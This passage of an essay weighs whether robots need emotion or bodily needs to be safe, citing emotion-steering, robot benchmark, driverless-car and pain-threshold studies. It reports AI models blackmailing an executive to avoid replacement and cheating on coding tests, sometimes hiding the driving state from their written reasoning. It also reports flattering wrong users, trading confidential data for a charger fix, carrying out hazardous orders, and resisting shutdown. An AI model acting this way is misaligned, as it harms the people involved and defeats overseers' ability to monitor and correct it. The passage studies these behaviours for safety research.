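Here *h* is the activation, |*h*| is its typical size, *v* is the emotion vector scaled to a length of 1, and *s* is the strength. When *s* is 0.05, the push is 5% of the typical activation size.

In one scenario, the model played an assistant that handles a company's email. It learned that the company was about to replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. In another, it had to write code to add up a list of numbers faster than was possible. It could report that the task was impossible or cheat with a shortcut that worked only on the kind of list used in the tests.

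| Change to the model (*s* = 0.05) | Blackmailed the executive | Cheated on the coding task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| More "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Less "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| Less "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| More "calm" | 0% | 0% |

Other emotions had less predictable effects. Weakening "nervous" made blackmail more common, and the model's justifications became confident, with few of its usual moral reservations. Strengthening "angry" increased blackmail up to a point, but strengthening it further led the model to tell the whole company about the affair, which removed its leverage. Strengthening either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so whether a state is pleasant doesn't determine whether it is dangerous.

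Strengthening "calm", "happy" or "loving" also made the model more likely to agree with users who were wrong. When a user believed that their paintings predicted disasters, a more "loving" model told them this was a profound gift. A household robot in that state might go along with an unsteady old man who insists he can climb the ladder safely.

The study tested a model with no body, entirely in text. The blackmail test also used an early version of the model, because the released version recognised the test too often to blackmail anyone. The percentages therefore don't predict how often a robot would harm people, but they are good evidence that emotion-like patterns can cause harmful choices. Even when nobody was strengthening the patterns, prompts that produced more "desperate" activity also tended to produce more blackmail. The study's closest equivalent to a robot running out of battery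 came during a long coding session, when the "desperate" pattern rose as the model noted how much of its text allowance it had used with work still to do.

### A household robot with a low battery

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models in practical jobs, put six models in charge of a small wheeled robot with a camera, a laser scanner and a tray, but no arms (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025, *Butter-Bench*). The model chose actions such as driving a set distance, taking a photograph, going to a point on the map or sending a message. The main task was to fetch butter and deliver it to somebody. Three people also operated the robot remotely with the same tools.

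| Task | Best score by any model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Find the delivered packages | 100% | 100% |
| Work out which package holds the butter | 80% | 100% |
| Notice that the user has moved | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the user has taken the butter | 20% | 67% |
| Reach the kitchen in short stages | 60% | 100% |
| Complete the whole errand | 40% | 100% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model, averaged 40% across all the tasks, and people averaged 95%. Each model had only five attempts at each task, so differences between models mean little. But none of the six models noticed the user's absence in any of their 30 combined attempts, so a true success rate above 10% is unlikely.

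The two weakest results matter most for people nearby. In one run, a robot controlled by Grok 4 announced that it had delivered the butter, then left for its charger six seconds later without waiting for an answer. If the tray had held hot soup, the robot might have driven off as somebody reached for the bowl.

The robot also endangered itself. Models drove it down stairs until the researchers told them it had wheels. Another time, a model moved the robot closer to some stairs to photograph them as a warning to people, and drove it off the edge. The model had identified the hazard but couldn't control the robot's distance from it. A downward-facing sensor wired to the wheels, as in many robot vacuum cleaners, would have helped more than a fear of falling.

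Sharrock and colleagues then tested whether a low battery would weaken a model's safeguards. They made it appear that the model's battery was running down and its charger was broken, and offered to fix the charger in exchange for confidential information from a laptop that someone had left open. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture of the screen, though it may not have recognized that the document was confidential. GPT-5 refused to read out the text but, after a colleague offered to come and close the laptop, revealed where it was, as a sensible employee arguably would.

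The report gives no results for the same request with a full battery, so it can't show that the low battery made any difference. A better test would repeat the request a hundred times with the battery at 10% and a hundred times at 90%. If the researchers also measured the "desperate" pattern, they could find out whether a battery running low has the same effect in a robot as a threat of replacement had in text.

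The idea for the test came from an accident during early development, when the charging dock failed while Claude Sonnet 3.5 was running the robot. At first the model replied sensibly and recommended that a person check the dock. But the software kept repeating the instruction to dock, and by about the twentieth attempt the model was writing pages of mock psychiatric notes and a musical about its failure to charge. These replies could equally reflect panic or a comic style the model had learned from the internet, and nobody measured its activations. They did nothing to get the robot charged. Sharrock and colleagues couldn't reproduce this behavior in newer models, although Claude Sonnet 4 used more capital letters and emojis after each failure.

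All of these models are now more than a year old, and their successors are much better at operating robots. *Inspect Robots* (2026) reports that on four robot tasks in October 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 33 percentage points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 24 points higher than Opus 5. A low score for practical skill in 2025 is therefore weak evidence that a robot must have a body with needs. The low-battery question still matters for more capable robots, because they could do more harm if pressure does weaken their safeguards.

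### Judging danger at second hand

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test how well models recognise physical danger. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) describes the first version, which drew on injury reports from about 100 hospitals in the United States. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a second version, which used the same kind of report to build written scenarios, generated videos and images. In one scenario, a three-year-old has one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth. The model has to choose the most likely injury and judge how severe it would be and whether a proposed action would help.

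In September 2025, the three leading models correctly identified the type of injury in an average of 92.3% of written scenarios. Their knowledge came from people who had been hurt or had treated injuries, so it depended on human pain even though the models felt none. The children in Pakistan who couldn't feel pain had also learned which events are supposed to hurt.

Those children still injured themselves because they lacked information about their own bodies, and the models had a similar weakness. Jindal and colleagues gave the models a limit, such as a maximum load of 10 kg per arm, and asked them to point to objects in a picture that the robot could safely handle. Even the best model broke the limit 38.6% of the time, and the shape and type of the gripper caused the most errors. Practice handling objects might have improved the results. But the models also did better when they had more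 time to reason, and a model trained on worked examples of such reasoning outperformed all the others, so instruction seems to be another way to learn a body's limits.

The models also did worse with video than with text, with an accuracy gap of 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.75 seconds on average when picking the last moment at which a robot could have prevented an injury. If the robot carrying boiling water towards a running child were late by that much, it would brake after the collision.

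Newer models do much better on related tests. Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, gives the figures that Google DeepMind published in July 2026:

| Model | Follows safety instructions | Human proximity test (1 m) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |

The two Gemini models are only about four months apart. Google DeepMind describes the newer one's training data as general data plus examples of reasoning about physical tasks, and doesn't mention anything like a need to stay intact. Scores like these would be hard to explain if a robot could learn to respect danger only by having something at stake. They also count against the idea, which the point-light test was supposed to support, that recognising people requires internal embodiment.

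The scores are still too low for the planner to be a robot's only protection. If it had to judge 50 times a day whether somebody was too close, a 7% error rate would mean three or four mistakes a day. Speed is also a problem, because a child one metre away and closing at 2.5 metres per second arrives in 0.4 seconds, and the robot with the boiling water needs half a second to brake. Utomo also notes that the planner's streaming service accepts only one image per second. At that speed, the gap between robot and child would shrink by 2.5 metres between images.

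Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that the planner stopped a humanoid when a person came near and resumed work only once the area was clear. But Google DeepMind warns in *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* that stopping for people "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system", and it forbids customers to use the planner where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. For now, the override that the weak claim requires has to come from something faster and more reliable than a language model.

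### Recognising a hazard and acting on it

Some models have recognised dangers without avoiding them, much as people with pain asymbolia do. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviews several tests in simulated homes. In SafeAgentBench (2024), models refused only 5–10% of hazardous instructions. In AGENTSAFE (2025), even models that perceived hazards well almost never refused to create them.

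This is the best evidence in this area for the view that knowledge of danger is useless to an agent that doesn't care, but there is a simpler explanation. Developers trained these models to follow instructions, and a model can describe a risk accurately and still carry out the order. In IS-Bench, another simulated test, prompting models to reason about safety as they worked made them safer, though they completed fewer tasks. That would be surprising if the models were unsafe because they lacked a feeling or a bodily need.

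Newer models refuse more often, at least when the danger is obvious. *Inspect Robots* gave six models control of a robot and four unsafe instructions. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash refused to mutilate a human-shaped doll in most trials, but GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Sol did not. Refusing in most trials is a low standard for such an instruction. The difference between models appears to depend on how their developers trained them, since none of the six has a body to protect.

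Refusing bad orders is also only part of safe behaviour, because a robot can carry out a harmless order, such as bringing the soup, in a dangerous way. *From bits to atoms* (2026) points out that tests of text cover few of the consequences of physical action, and that resetting a simulation doesn't show that a robot could recover from a mistake. The newer ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark comes closer to what a robot has to do. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, it tests whether a planner refuses tasks that break its limits, triggers a protective stop when a person is too close or the hardware fails, holds back tasks that the movement model can't manage, and asks for help when an instruction is unclear. None of these behaviours requires the robot to value its own survival.

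### Functional emotion without character

A model that behaves well in tests may not behave well elsewhere. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, accepts that language models have emotion-like states that affect what they do, but argues that they lack character, meaning a stable set of emotional dispositions. Character would also require a body or something like it to regulate, so that good and bad outcomes matter to the system itself; continuity over time, so that emotional episodes add up to a history; and a model of itself that ties this history to lasting values. Without these, good behaviour might only match what evaluators approve of, and could disappear when the incentives change.

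The emotion study supports Zare on continuity. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the emotion patterns mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words. The same patterns represent the emotions of the assistant, the user and fictional characters, and the researchers found no lasting mood that belonged to the assistant. The model still has access to earlier text, so a past event can influence it as long as that text is available. In Butter-Bench, the researchers cleared the text between tasks, so a robot that had just fallen down the stairs would have started its next task with no record of the fall.

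A steering push of 5% turned an assistant that usually refrained from blackmail into one that usually committed it. This isn't a fair test of whether the assistant has a stable character, because the researchers changed the model's internal state directly. A drug can also make a decent person behave badly, and we don't conclude that the person never had a character. Zare's proposal to test whether dispositions survive changes in circumstances and incentives is fairer. The low-battery experiment would be a good example if somebody ran it with a proper comparison.

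Zare's first condition is the hardest to accept as a way to make robots safe. In the blackmail scenario, the assistant had no real stake in its survival, but it had learned from people how someone with such a stake behaves. When "desperate" was strengthened, it concluded that threatening the executive was its only chance to survive. Robots run by language models have also reportedly resisted shutdown. A real need for charge or repair would give a robot more occasions for desperation, and more reason to accept an offer to mend its charger in return for a secret. Zare recognises part of this problem, and states that a system could meet all three conditions and still organise itself around indefensible ends.

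A longer record of past events doesn't necessarily help a robot. Claude Sonnet 3.5 had a record of its failed attempts to dock, and its replies became less useful as that record grew. A robot needs to learn from a near miss, but it also needs to stop returning to a problem it can't solve and wait for a technician.

Gemini Robotics ER 2 improved at stopping for people without acquiring stakes, an autobiography or a settled self, so a robot evidently doesn't need character to get better at a specific safety task. Zare's argument is stronger for situations that no benchmark covers, where a robot has to work out for itself what matters. Even there, the robot would rely mainly on lasting values, which a designer could try to instil without giving it anything to lose.

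### Safeguard and hazard

Emotion-like states in language models seem to make them either safer or more dangerous, depending on the state and what triggers it. Nervousness seemed to hold the model back from blackmail. Alarm at somebody else's overdose might also be a safeguard, if it turns out to affect what the model does. Desperation about being replaced or failing a task was a hazard. In these examples, the helpful states concerned harm to other people or doubts about the model's own conduct, while the harmful one concerned the model's own survival or success. This is nearly the opposite of what the middle claim implies, at least where people's safety is at stake. The evidence comes from one model working in text, so the tests need to be repeated with a robot.

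Removing the emotions would be difficult and perhaps unwise. Sofroniew and colleagues warn that a model trained to suppress them might fail to respond to situations that deserve concern, or might learn to hide the states while still acting on them. Hiding is a practical worry because the model with "desperate" strengthened sometimes cheated on the coding task without showing any desperation in its written reasoning. Someone who read only a robot's stated plans could likewise miss the desperation behind its actions.

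They suggest monitoring the patterns directly and adding scrutiny when a dangerous one becomes strong. A robot could slow its arms and call a person when its "desperate" reading is high. The planner shouldn't be able to switch this monitor off the way Brand's patient Charles switched off his shocks. Developers would also have to avoid training the model to keep the reading low, since it might learn to do so without becoming less likely to cheat. An emotion-like state would then help keep people safe because engineers could measure it, whether or not the robot felt anything.

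## The safety record of deployed robots without affect

In September 2026 Agility Robotics, an American company, unveiled Digit 5, a two-legged warehouse robot that walks round people, stops, or sits down when they come too close. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, wrote that it "cowers in apparent fear" when somebody turns a corner. The movement does look like fear, but fear normally protects the animal that feels it. Digit 5 is 1.81 m tall and weighs 129 kg (Фокин, 2026, *Андроид Agility Robotics присел при опасном сближении с людьми*), so a person walking past is little threat to it, but it could badly hurt the person by falling over.

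Agility attributes the behaviour to sensors, detection software and a safety controller. If robots built this way can work among people without hurting them, then the middle claim, that a safe robot must have needs of its own, and the strong claim, that it must feel, are both false in those settings.

### How Digit 5 responds to people

Agility's humanoid robot uses cameras and other sensors to monitor its surroundings, and a program on its onboard NVIDIA computer detects people. The robot then changes course, stops or sits, depending on what it has detected. It also gives visual and sound signals before it moves, as Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports.

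The computer includes a small safety processor beside the hardware that runs the AI. NVIDIA describes this processor as physically isolated, with its own power, clocks and connections, so a crash in the AI software should not disable the safety functions. Agility Robotics had already added a dedicated safety computer to an earlier Digit, to intervene if the main control system had a bug or made a bad decision, according to the company's *Built for the Real World*. Both designs keep safety functions separate from the main control system, the opposite of Pessoa's proposal to merge emotion with every part of a robot.

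According to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*, that earlier safety computer met "performance level d", which allows at most one dangerous failure per million hours on average. If 500 such robots each worked 4,000 hours a year, they could have up to two dangerous failures a year on average. A failure would hurt somebody only if a person were close at the time.

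The grade covers failures of the control system, not a detector's failure to recognise someone crouching behind a pallet. If people approached each of the 500 robots 100 times a day and the detector missed one approach in 10,000, the fleet would miss five approaches a day. The learned detector is therefore probably the weakest part of the system. Agility says it wants to measure how often such models fail, detect failures as they happen and keep checking the models after deployment. NVIDIA is inspecting Digit's safety software before an outside body certifies it.

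Protection can also come from outside the robot. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) describes a handheld stop control and a site-wide system that gives the robot information from beyond its own sensors. NVIDIA has a similar design for driverless forklifts, which often stop needlessly inside a lorry trailer because they detect its walls as obstacles. Cameras in the building check that nobody is in the loading area, and the system then suspends the forklift's own protective functions until somebody enters.

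An isolated processor controls when the forklift's alarm is muted, so the planner cannot mute it to finish a job, the way Brand's patient Charles disconnected the wire that gave him shocks. A separate monitor restores the forklift's protection if steam covers a camera or a light goes out. The monitor provides an internal signal about the system's own condition, much like the uncertainty variable that Kadambi and colleagues want to add to AI models, and it does not depend on a need to survive.

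Digit 5 has no safety record yet, because the first customers will receive it in the first half of 2027. Earlier Digits have worked more than 65,000 hours, but behind barriers, so those hours are weak evidence of how safely the robot behaves among people. Even if the robots had worked all those hours without barriers and hurt nobody, the true rate could be as high as one injury every 22,000 hours, at 95% confidence, or about one every eleven years of full-time work. Progress has also been slower than Agility hoped. In early 2025 its chief executive, Peggy Johnson, said that no humanoid was certified to work outside a protected area, and ITPro's *Can robots work safely alongside humans?* reported that the company expected Digit to leave its enclosure that year.

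### Keeping a safe distance

Engineers have a standard way to decide how close a person may come before a robot has to stop. They call it speed and separation monitoring. The robot needs enough room to come to rest before the person can reach it:

*S* = *v*ₕ(*t*ᵣ + *t*ₛ) + *v*ᵣ*t*ᵣ + *b* + *c*

Here *v*ₕ is the person's speed, *v*ᵣ is the robot's speed, *t*ᵣ is the time the robot takes to react, *t*ₛ is the time it then takes to stop, *b* is its braking distance, and *c* is a margin for measurement errors and for an outstretched hand.

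Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 m/s while the robot moves towards the person at 1 m/s. The robot reacts in 0.1 seconds, then takes 0.5 seconds and 0.25 m to stop. To keep a margin of 0.2 m, it must start reacting when they are 1.51 m apart. If it slows to half its speed and brakes equally hard, it can let the person come much closer before it has to stop.

| Part of the distance | Robot at 1 m/s | Robot at 0.5 m/s |
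|---|---|---|
| Person's walk until the robot is still | 0.96 m | 0.56 m |
| Robot's movement before it brakes | 0.10 m | 0.05 m |
| Robot's movement while braking | 0.25 m | 0.06 m |
| Margin | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Total | 1.51 m | 0.87 m |

A robot can slow down as somebody approaches and stop only if they keep coming. It does this with simple arithmetic, although it may look increasingly nervous.

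The safe distance of 1.51 m assumes an adult walking at 1.6 m/s and brakes in good condition. Somebody running at 3 m/s would need 2.35 m. If worn brakes doubled the stopping time to one second and the braking distance to 0.5 m, the safe distance for a walking adult would rise to 2.56 m. A robot that kept using 1.51 m would still be moving when the person reached it.

This is a good argument for internal embodiment, since the robot should monitor its brakes, but it doesn't support the middle claim. The brakes matter here because the robot could injure someone, and an engineer would want the same check on a robot that had no stake in its own survival.

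### Filters that correct a command

Stopping is a crude response that can itself cause injury, for example when a robot is carrying boiling water. A safety filter interferes less, passing safe commands from the planner to the motors and changing unsafe ones as little as it can. Many filters use a control barrier function, a method that the engineer Aaron Ames and others developed in its present form during the 2010s.

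The designer first writes a function *h* that is positive or zero in every safe state and negative in every unsafe one. If a robot must stay at least 0.5 m from people, *h* can be its distance from the nearest person minus 0.5. The filter then allows only commands that satisfy

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*

where α is a positive constant. The robot may approach the edge of the safe set, but it must approach more slowly the nearer it gets, and at the edge, where *h* is zero, it may not go any further. Among the commands that pass this test, the filter picks the one closest to what the planner asked for.

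With α at 1 per second, a robot 2.5 m from a stationary person can approach at up to 2 m/s, so the filter leaves a command to drive at 1 m/s unchanged. At 1 m, it cuts the command to 0.5 m/s. If the person is 1.5 m away and walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the robot has to back away at 0.6 m/s. A command to move sideways may need no change.

If the robot starts in a safe state and always has a permitted command available, it will stay in a safe state. This is a mathematical guarantee, which no emotion-based design has. But it applies to the real robot only as far as the model of the robot and its surroundings is accurate. If a camera places a child 2 m away when she is 1.2 m away, the filter gets the wrong value of *h*. Real robots also can't change speed instantly, so the designer has to allow for braking when defining the safe set.

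Sometimes no permitted command exists. A robot with its back to a wall, for example, can't retreat at 0.6 m/s. The robot with the pot must also avoid braking hard enough to spill the water, and if the child is already too close, it can't meet both conditions. The designer must decide in advance which condition gives way, perhaps by giving each a penalty in proportion to the likely injury. The robot then has to appraise the scene quickly, and the need for quick appraisal is the best argument for something like emotion. But this appraisal is a much smaller job than running the whole robot, and the penalties still concern injuries to people.

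### Why a humanoid can't simply switch off

Engineers normally design machines to become safe when they lose power. When someone cuts the power to a robot arm bolted to the floor, brakes lock its joints in place. But a two-legged robot needs its motors to keep correcting its balance, so cutting its power makes it fall.

Agility connected an early version of its Digit robot to an external safety controller, which created a new hazard because the robot fell over whenever communication between them failed. The company later moved the controller on board and added a Category 1 stop. Unlike a Category 0 stop, which cuts the power at once, this keeps the motors powered until the robot has come to rest without falling, as heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains.

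If a robot 1.81 m tall toppled like a rigid pole, its head would hit the floor at about 7 m/s (26 km/h), although bending knees would change that. It could also strike anybody within 1.81 m. In the worked example, the largest distance the robot had to keep from a person was 1.51 m, so it could keep that distance and still land on them. Sitting down makes sense because a seated robot is lower and no longer has to balance.

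Defenders of the middle claim could cite this as support. Keeping its balance is a form of homeostasis for the robot, and people's safety depends on it here. Among deployed machines, this is the clearest case of a robot protecting bystanders by maintaining itself. But staying upright can sometimes endanger someone. A robot that valued standing for its own sake might step onto a person's foot to regain its balance, or refuse to sit. Digit 5 instead gives up both standing and its task because a person is near.

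The need to balance also makes a legged robot's protective functions harder to test, because they are less separate from the rest of the robot. During a Category 1 stop, the battery, motors and balancing software must all keep working, so the robot's safety depends on some of its most complicated parts.

### Standards in late 2026

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised its main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, in 2025. The revision incorporated rules for robots that share a space with workers, including contact limits based on measurements of human pain. In its proposal for a new standard, ISO explained why existing standards don't suit a robot like Digit. ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of a robot moving around, the standard for driverless trucks excludes machines that have to balance, and ISO 13482, which covers service robots, doesn't apply to industry.

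The new standard, ISO 25785-1, is for industrial robots that could become unstable without power. It had reached committee draft by June 2026, according to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) reports that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, which would put publication in mid-2028, a year or more after the first customers receive Digit 5. Until then, manufacturers can certify a robot's parts against general standards for safety electronics and software. Agility, NVIDIA and Novanta all contribute to the new standard, and they have both experience that few others have and an interest in rules that their own products can pass.

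Even when it is finished, the standard won't cover household robots, because it applies only to workplaces closed to the public. It also excludes hazardous loads such as molten metal and acid. The relevant standard for homes is ISO 13482, which dates from 2014. The revised version, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), was still unpublished in April 2026.

### Driverless cars compared with human drivers

The largest record of machines acting among people without affect comes from the road. Waymo, a company that grew out of Google's self-driving car project, runs taxis with nobody at the wheel. Waymo reports that by June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles in this way in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares its crashes with the number that human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance in the same places. Its published rates and percentages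 imply roughly these figures:

| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected with human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | −95% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | −82% |
| Pedestrian crash with an injury | 7 | 93 | −93% |
| Cyclist crash with an injury | 9 | 65 | −86% |
| Front-to-rear crash with an injury | 88 | 169 | −48% |

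Waymo's crash count comes from reports that American law requires, and it includes every injury to anyone involved, whoever was at fault. The figures for human drivers come from police records for the same areas. Waymo weights these figures towards the districts where its cars drive most, because busy streets have more crashes per mile.

About a third of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo also raises the human rate for injury crashes. Without this correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74% lower. The figure for serious injuries has no such correction and rests on only three crashes, but even allowing for chance, the reduction would be at least about 85%.

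This is a company's account of its own product, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, has done an independent study. The institute examined crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept those that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The injury figure is almost the same as Waymo's. For crashes of all kinds, Waymo had only 35% fewer than people in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

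The comparison has other limits. It leaves out motorways, and none of the cities has much snow. A car in a confusing situation can request advice from a person at a remote centre. The human average includes drivers who are drunk, drowsy or looking at a phone, so a sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat. Waymo doesn't yet give a separate result for deaths. American drivers are involved in roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so one would expect about three over this distance, too few for a reliable comparison. Crash counts also miss dangerous behaviour that doesn't lead to a crash. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses, where children may be about to cross the road.

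Still, this is strong evidence against the middle and strong claims on city streets. Human drivers have pain, fear and a life to lose, yet they injure people several times as often as driverless cars, which have none of these. A machine without fear can therefore be safer than the average person at a task where mistakes kill. This doesn't show that fear makes driving worse, since the cars also have sensors facing in every direction and never get tired.

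One could argue that the cars do have a kind of affect, because their designers penalised collisions heavily in training or testing. If such a penalty counts as affect, there is nothing left to dispute, since engineers already use such penalties. One could also argue that the fear in the system belongs to Waymo's engineers, who would be horrified if a car killed a child and designed it accordingly. That is probably true, and it may be why the cars are safe, but it means that the people have the concern, not the machine.

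One crash closely resembles the example of the child and the boiling water. In January 2026, a child ran into the road from behind a parked car near a school in Santa Monica, and a Waymo taxi hit the child. By the company's account, the taxi had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and the injuries were minor. Waymo estimated that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at 14 mph. Impact energy rises with the square of speed, so by that estimate the taxi hit the child with less than a fifth of the energy of a car driven by a human. The estimate is Waymo's own, but it illustrates how fast detection can make a collision less severe even when it is too late to avoid one.

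### Injuries and near misses

Robots without affect have killed people. Larry Layne of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health counted 41 robot-related deaths at work in the United States between 1992 and 2017. Most involved fixed robots that struck someone while moving under their own power, often during maintenance. Nathan Sanders and colleagues examined reports of severe injuries from 2015 to 2022 and found 77 robot accidents. Fixed robots mainly crushed or severed fingers and broke bones in the head and torso, while mobile robots mainly broke legs and feet.

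Deaths typically happen inside the robot's safety barrier. In 1979 Robert Williams climbed into a storage rack at a Ford plant in Michigan to fetch some parts, and a robot retrieving parts from the same rack struck and killed him. In 2023 a technician in South Korea was checking the sensor of a robot that stacked boxes of peppers when the robot seized him and crushed him against a conveyor belt, apparently because it had misidentified him as a box.

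Artificial pain would probably not have saved either man, since pressing on a human chest does not damage a machine that moves heavy crates all day. The robots had no way to recognise a person, and neither man had locked the power switch off before going in. These deaths therefore support the weak claim with regard to people's safety.

In 2018 a driverless test car belonging to Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Federal investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the impact, but its software kept changing its classification of her. Uber had also switched off the car's built-in emergency braking and made its own program wait a second before braking hard, to avoid sudden stops for false alarms, a problem Brand's team also had. The car's human supervisor wasn't watching the road.

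In 2023 a human-driven car in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked but hit her. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the taxi pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about six metres. A person would have known that somebody was under the car. This is perhaps the best case in the record for giving a machine a better sense of its own body, since pressure sensors on the underside might have kept the taxi from moving. But the software would have had to interpret their signal as a trapped person rather than as damage to the car, because pulling over may well be the right response to damage.

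Cruise has since closed. The IIHS study attributed 50 reportable crashes to Cruise's cars but gave no crash rate, because only Waymo had published its mileage. Waymo is the most successful company in the business, so its record doesn't represent driverless cars in general.

Humanoid robots have a much shorter history, and most of what is known about their safety comes from videos and lawsuits. In a 2025 video, a Unitree H1 hanging from a frame thrashed its arms and legs while people backed away. Its owner said the team had started a full-body control program while the robot's feet were off the ground. The program, designed to keep the robot upright, was in effect making repeated corrections that could not balance it while it hung. The incident is a limited example of how a machine's strong efforts to preserve itself can create danger. The same year, a former head of product safety at Figure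 AI, another humanoid maker, alleged in a lawsuit that one of the company's robots had malfunctioned and cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door while an employee stood nearby. The company disputes his account.

Robots can also contribute to injuries without touching anyone. The journalist Will Evans reported in 2020 that, in Amazon's internal records for 2016 to 2019, serious injuries were about 50% more common in warehouses with robots than in those without. The robots brought shelves to workers faster, so the workers had to lift and reach more often to keep up. Amazon disputed the interpretation. If Evans was right, the remedy was for managers to slow the pace of work, and a signal inside a robot would have helped only if it could also change the quota.

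### From narrow jobs to homes

Most of this record comes from machines that do one thing. *What "Safe Robot" Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) notes that most of the roughly five million industrial robots in use repeat a single task, such as painting cars. A self-driving taxi has a harder job, but it still has lanes, traffic lights and a map to follow, and it stays safe mainly by not touching anything.

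Rachman and colleagues also calculate how reliable a robot would need to be for general work. A robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day will make 100 mistakes a day. Most would be harmless, such as dropping a towel, but if one in a hundred could hurt somebody, the robot would still make one dangerous mistake a day. To make only one mistake of any kind in ten years, it would need to act as intended about 99.999997% of the time.

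A separate protective function that caught 999 in 1,000 of those dangerous mistakes would reduce the robot's injuries to people from about one a day to about one every three years. That is still far too often for a product in a million homes. The calculation also assumes that the planner and the protective function fail independently, but if both rely on the same camera, oil on the lens can make both fail at once.

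Supporters of affect can fairly argue that their case should be tested in homes, because nobody can list a home's hazards in advance. The safety record from factories and roads doesn't refute their case, but no robot with artificial fear or bodily needs has a record in homes to support it. Ordinary engineering has at least produced robots whose failures people can count and usually explain.

Care work poses a more basic problem for separation monitoring and minimum-distance filters, which keep robots away from people. A robot that helps an old man out of bed has to put its arms round him, and stopping halfway could drop him. It needs information about how hard it can safely hold him, whether he is slipping and whether he is in pain, and Waymo's 271 million miles of driving provide almost none of this.

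## People's pain, discomfort and trust as safety signals

Current safety rules use measurements of human pain to decide how hard a robot may press on a person. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that share a space with workers, limits the force and pressure on each part of the body to roughly the level at which contact starts to hurt. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, note that the 2025 revision of ISO 10218 adopted these limits unchanged. Robot safety rules therefore already use human affect, since they give the robot numerical limits based on pain that volunteers felt in a laboratory.

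### Measuring where pain begins

*Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body*, a summary from DGUV, the German accident insurers who paid for the work, describes the main experiment. Researchers pressed a probe against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and increased the force steadily until it hurt. For the median volunteer, pain began at 15 newtons on the chewing muscle and at 58 newtons on the pad of the index finger. Thresholds varied widely, from 35 to 102 newtons on the finger pad for the middle 80% of volunteers. The 12,047 measurements caused 16 small bruises.

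The earlier study covered only slow squeezing with a small, hard probe, and most of the specification's other limits are estimates from older literature. Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022), in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, tested 112 volunteers at 28 sites, leaving out the neck muscle because a blow there could affect vital nerves. To imitate squeezing, an experimenter turned a crank that drove a probe into the skin at about a millimetre per second until the volunteer stopped it with a hand switch. To imitate a collision, a pendulum struck the same spot repeatedly, slightly faster each time, until the volunteer said "stop". Sleep masks and headphones kept volunteers from tensing their muscles before each blow. With a blunt probe, they tolerated on average 1.8 times as much force in a collision as in squeezing.

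Contact within the specification's limits can still hurt. The specification sets its pressure limits at the 75th percentile of the volunteers' pain thresholds, so three-quarters of them had begun to feel pain at that pressure. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, a later trial, also found that pain began below the specification's limits, while the most that people could bear was above them. Mild pain is still a cautious limit, since Behrens and colleagues cite early findings that bruising starts at about three times the load.

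The pressure limits also differ greatly between studies. In Behrens and Pliske (2019), *Human-Robot Collaboration*, a small control group went through the same squeezing test as the original volunteers. The control group's results imply a limit of 40 newtons per square centimetre for the abdomen, compared with 140 in the original study, and 30 for the chewing muscle, compared with 110. The two groups' force thresholds were much closer, which suggests a problem with how the researchers measured or calculated pressure. Behrens and Pliske recommend replacing the older values.

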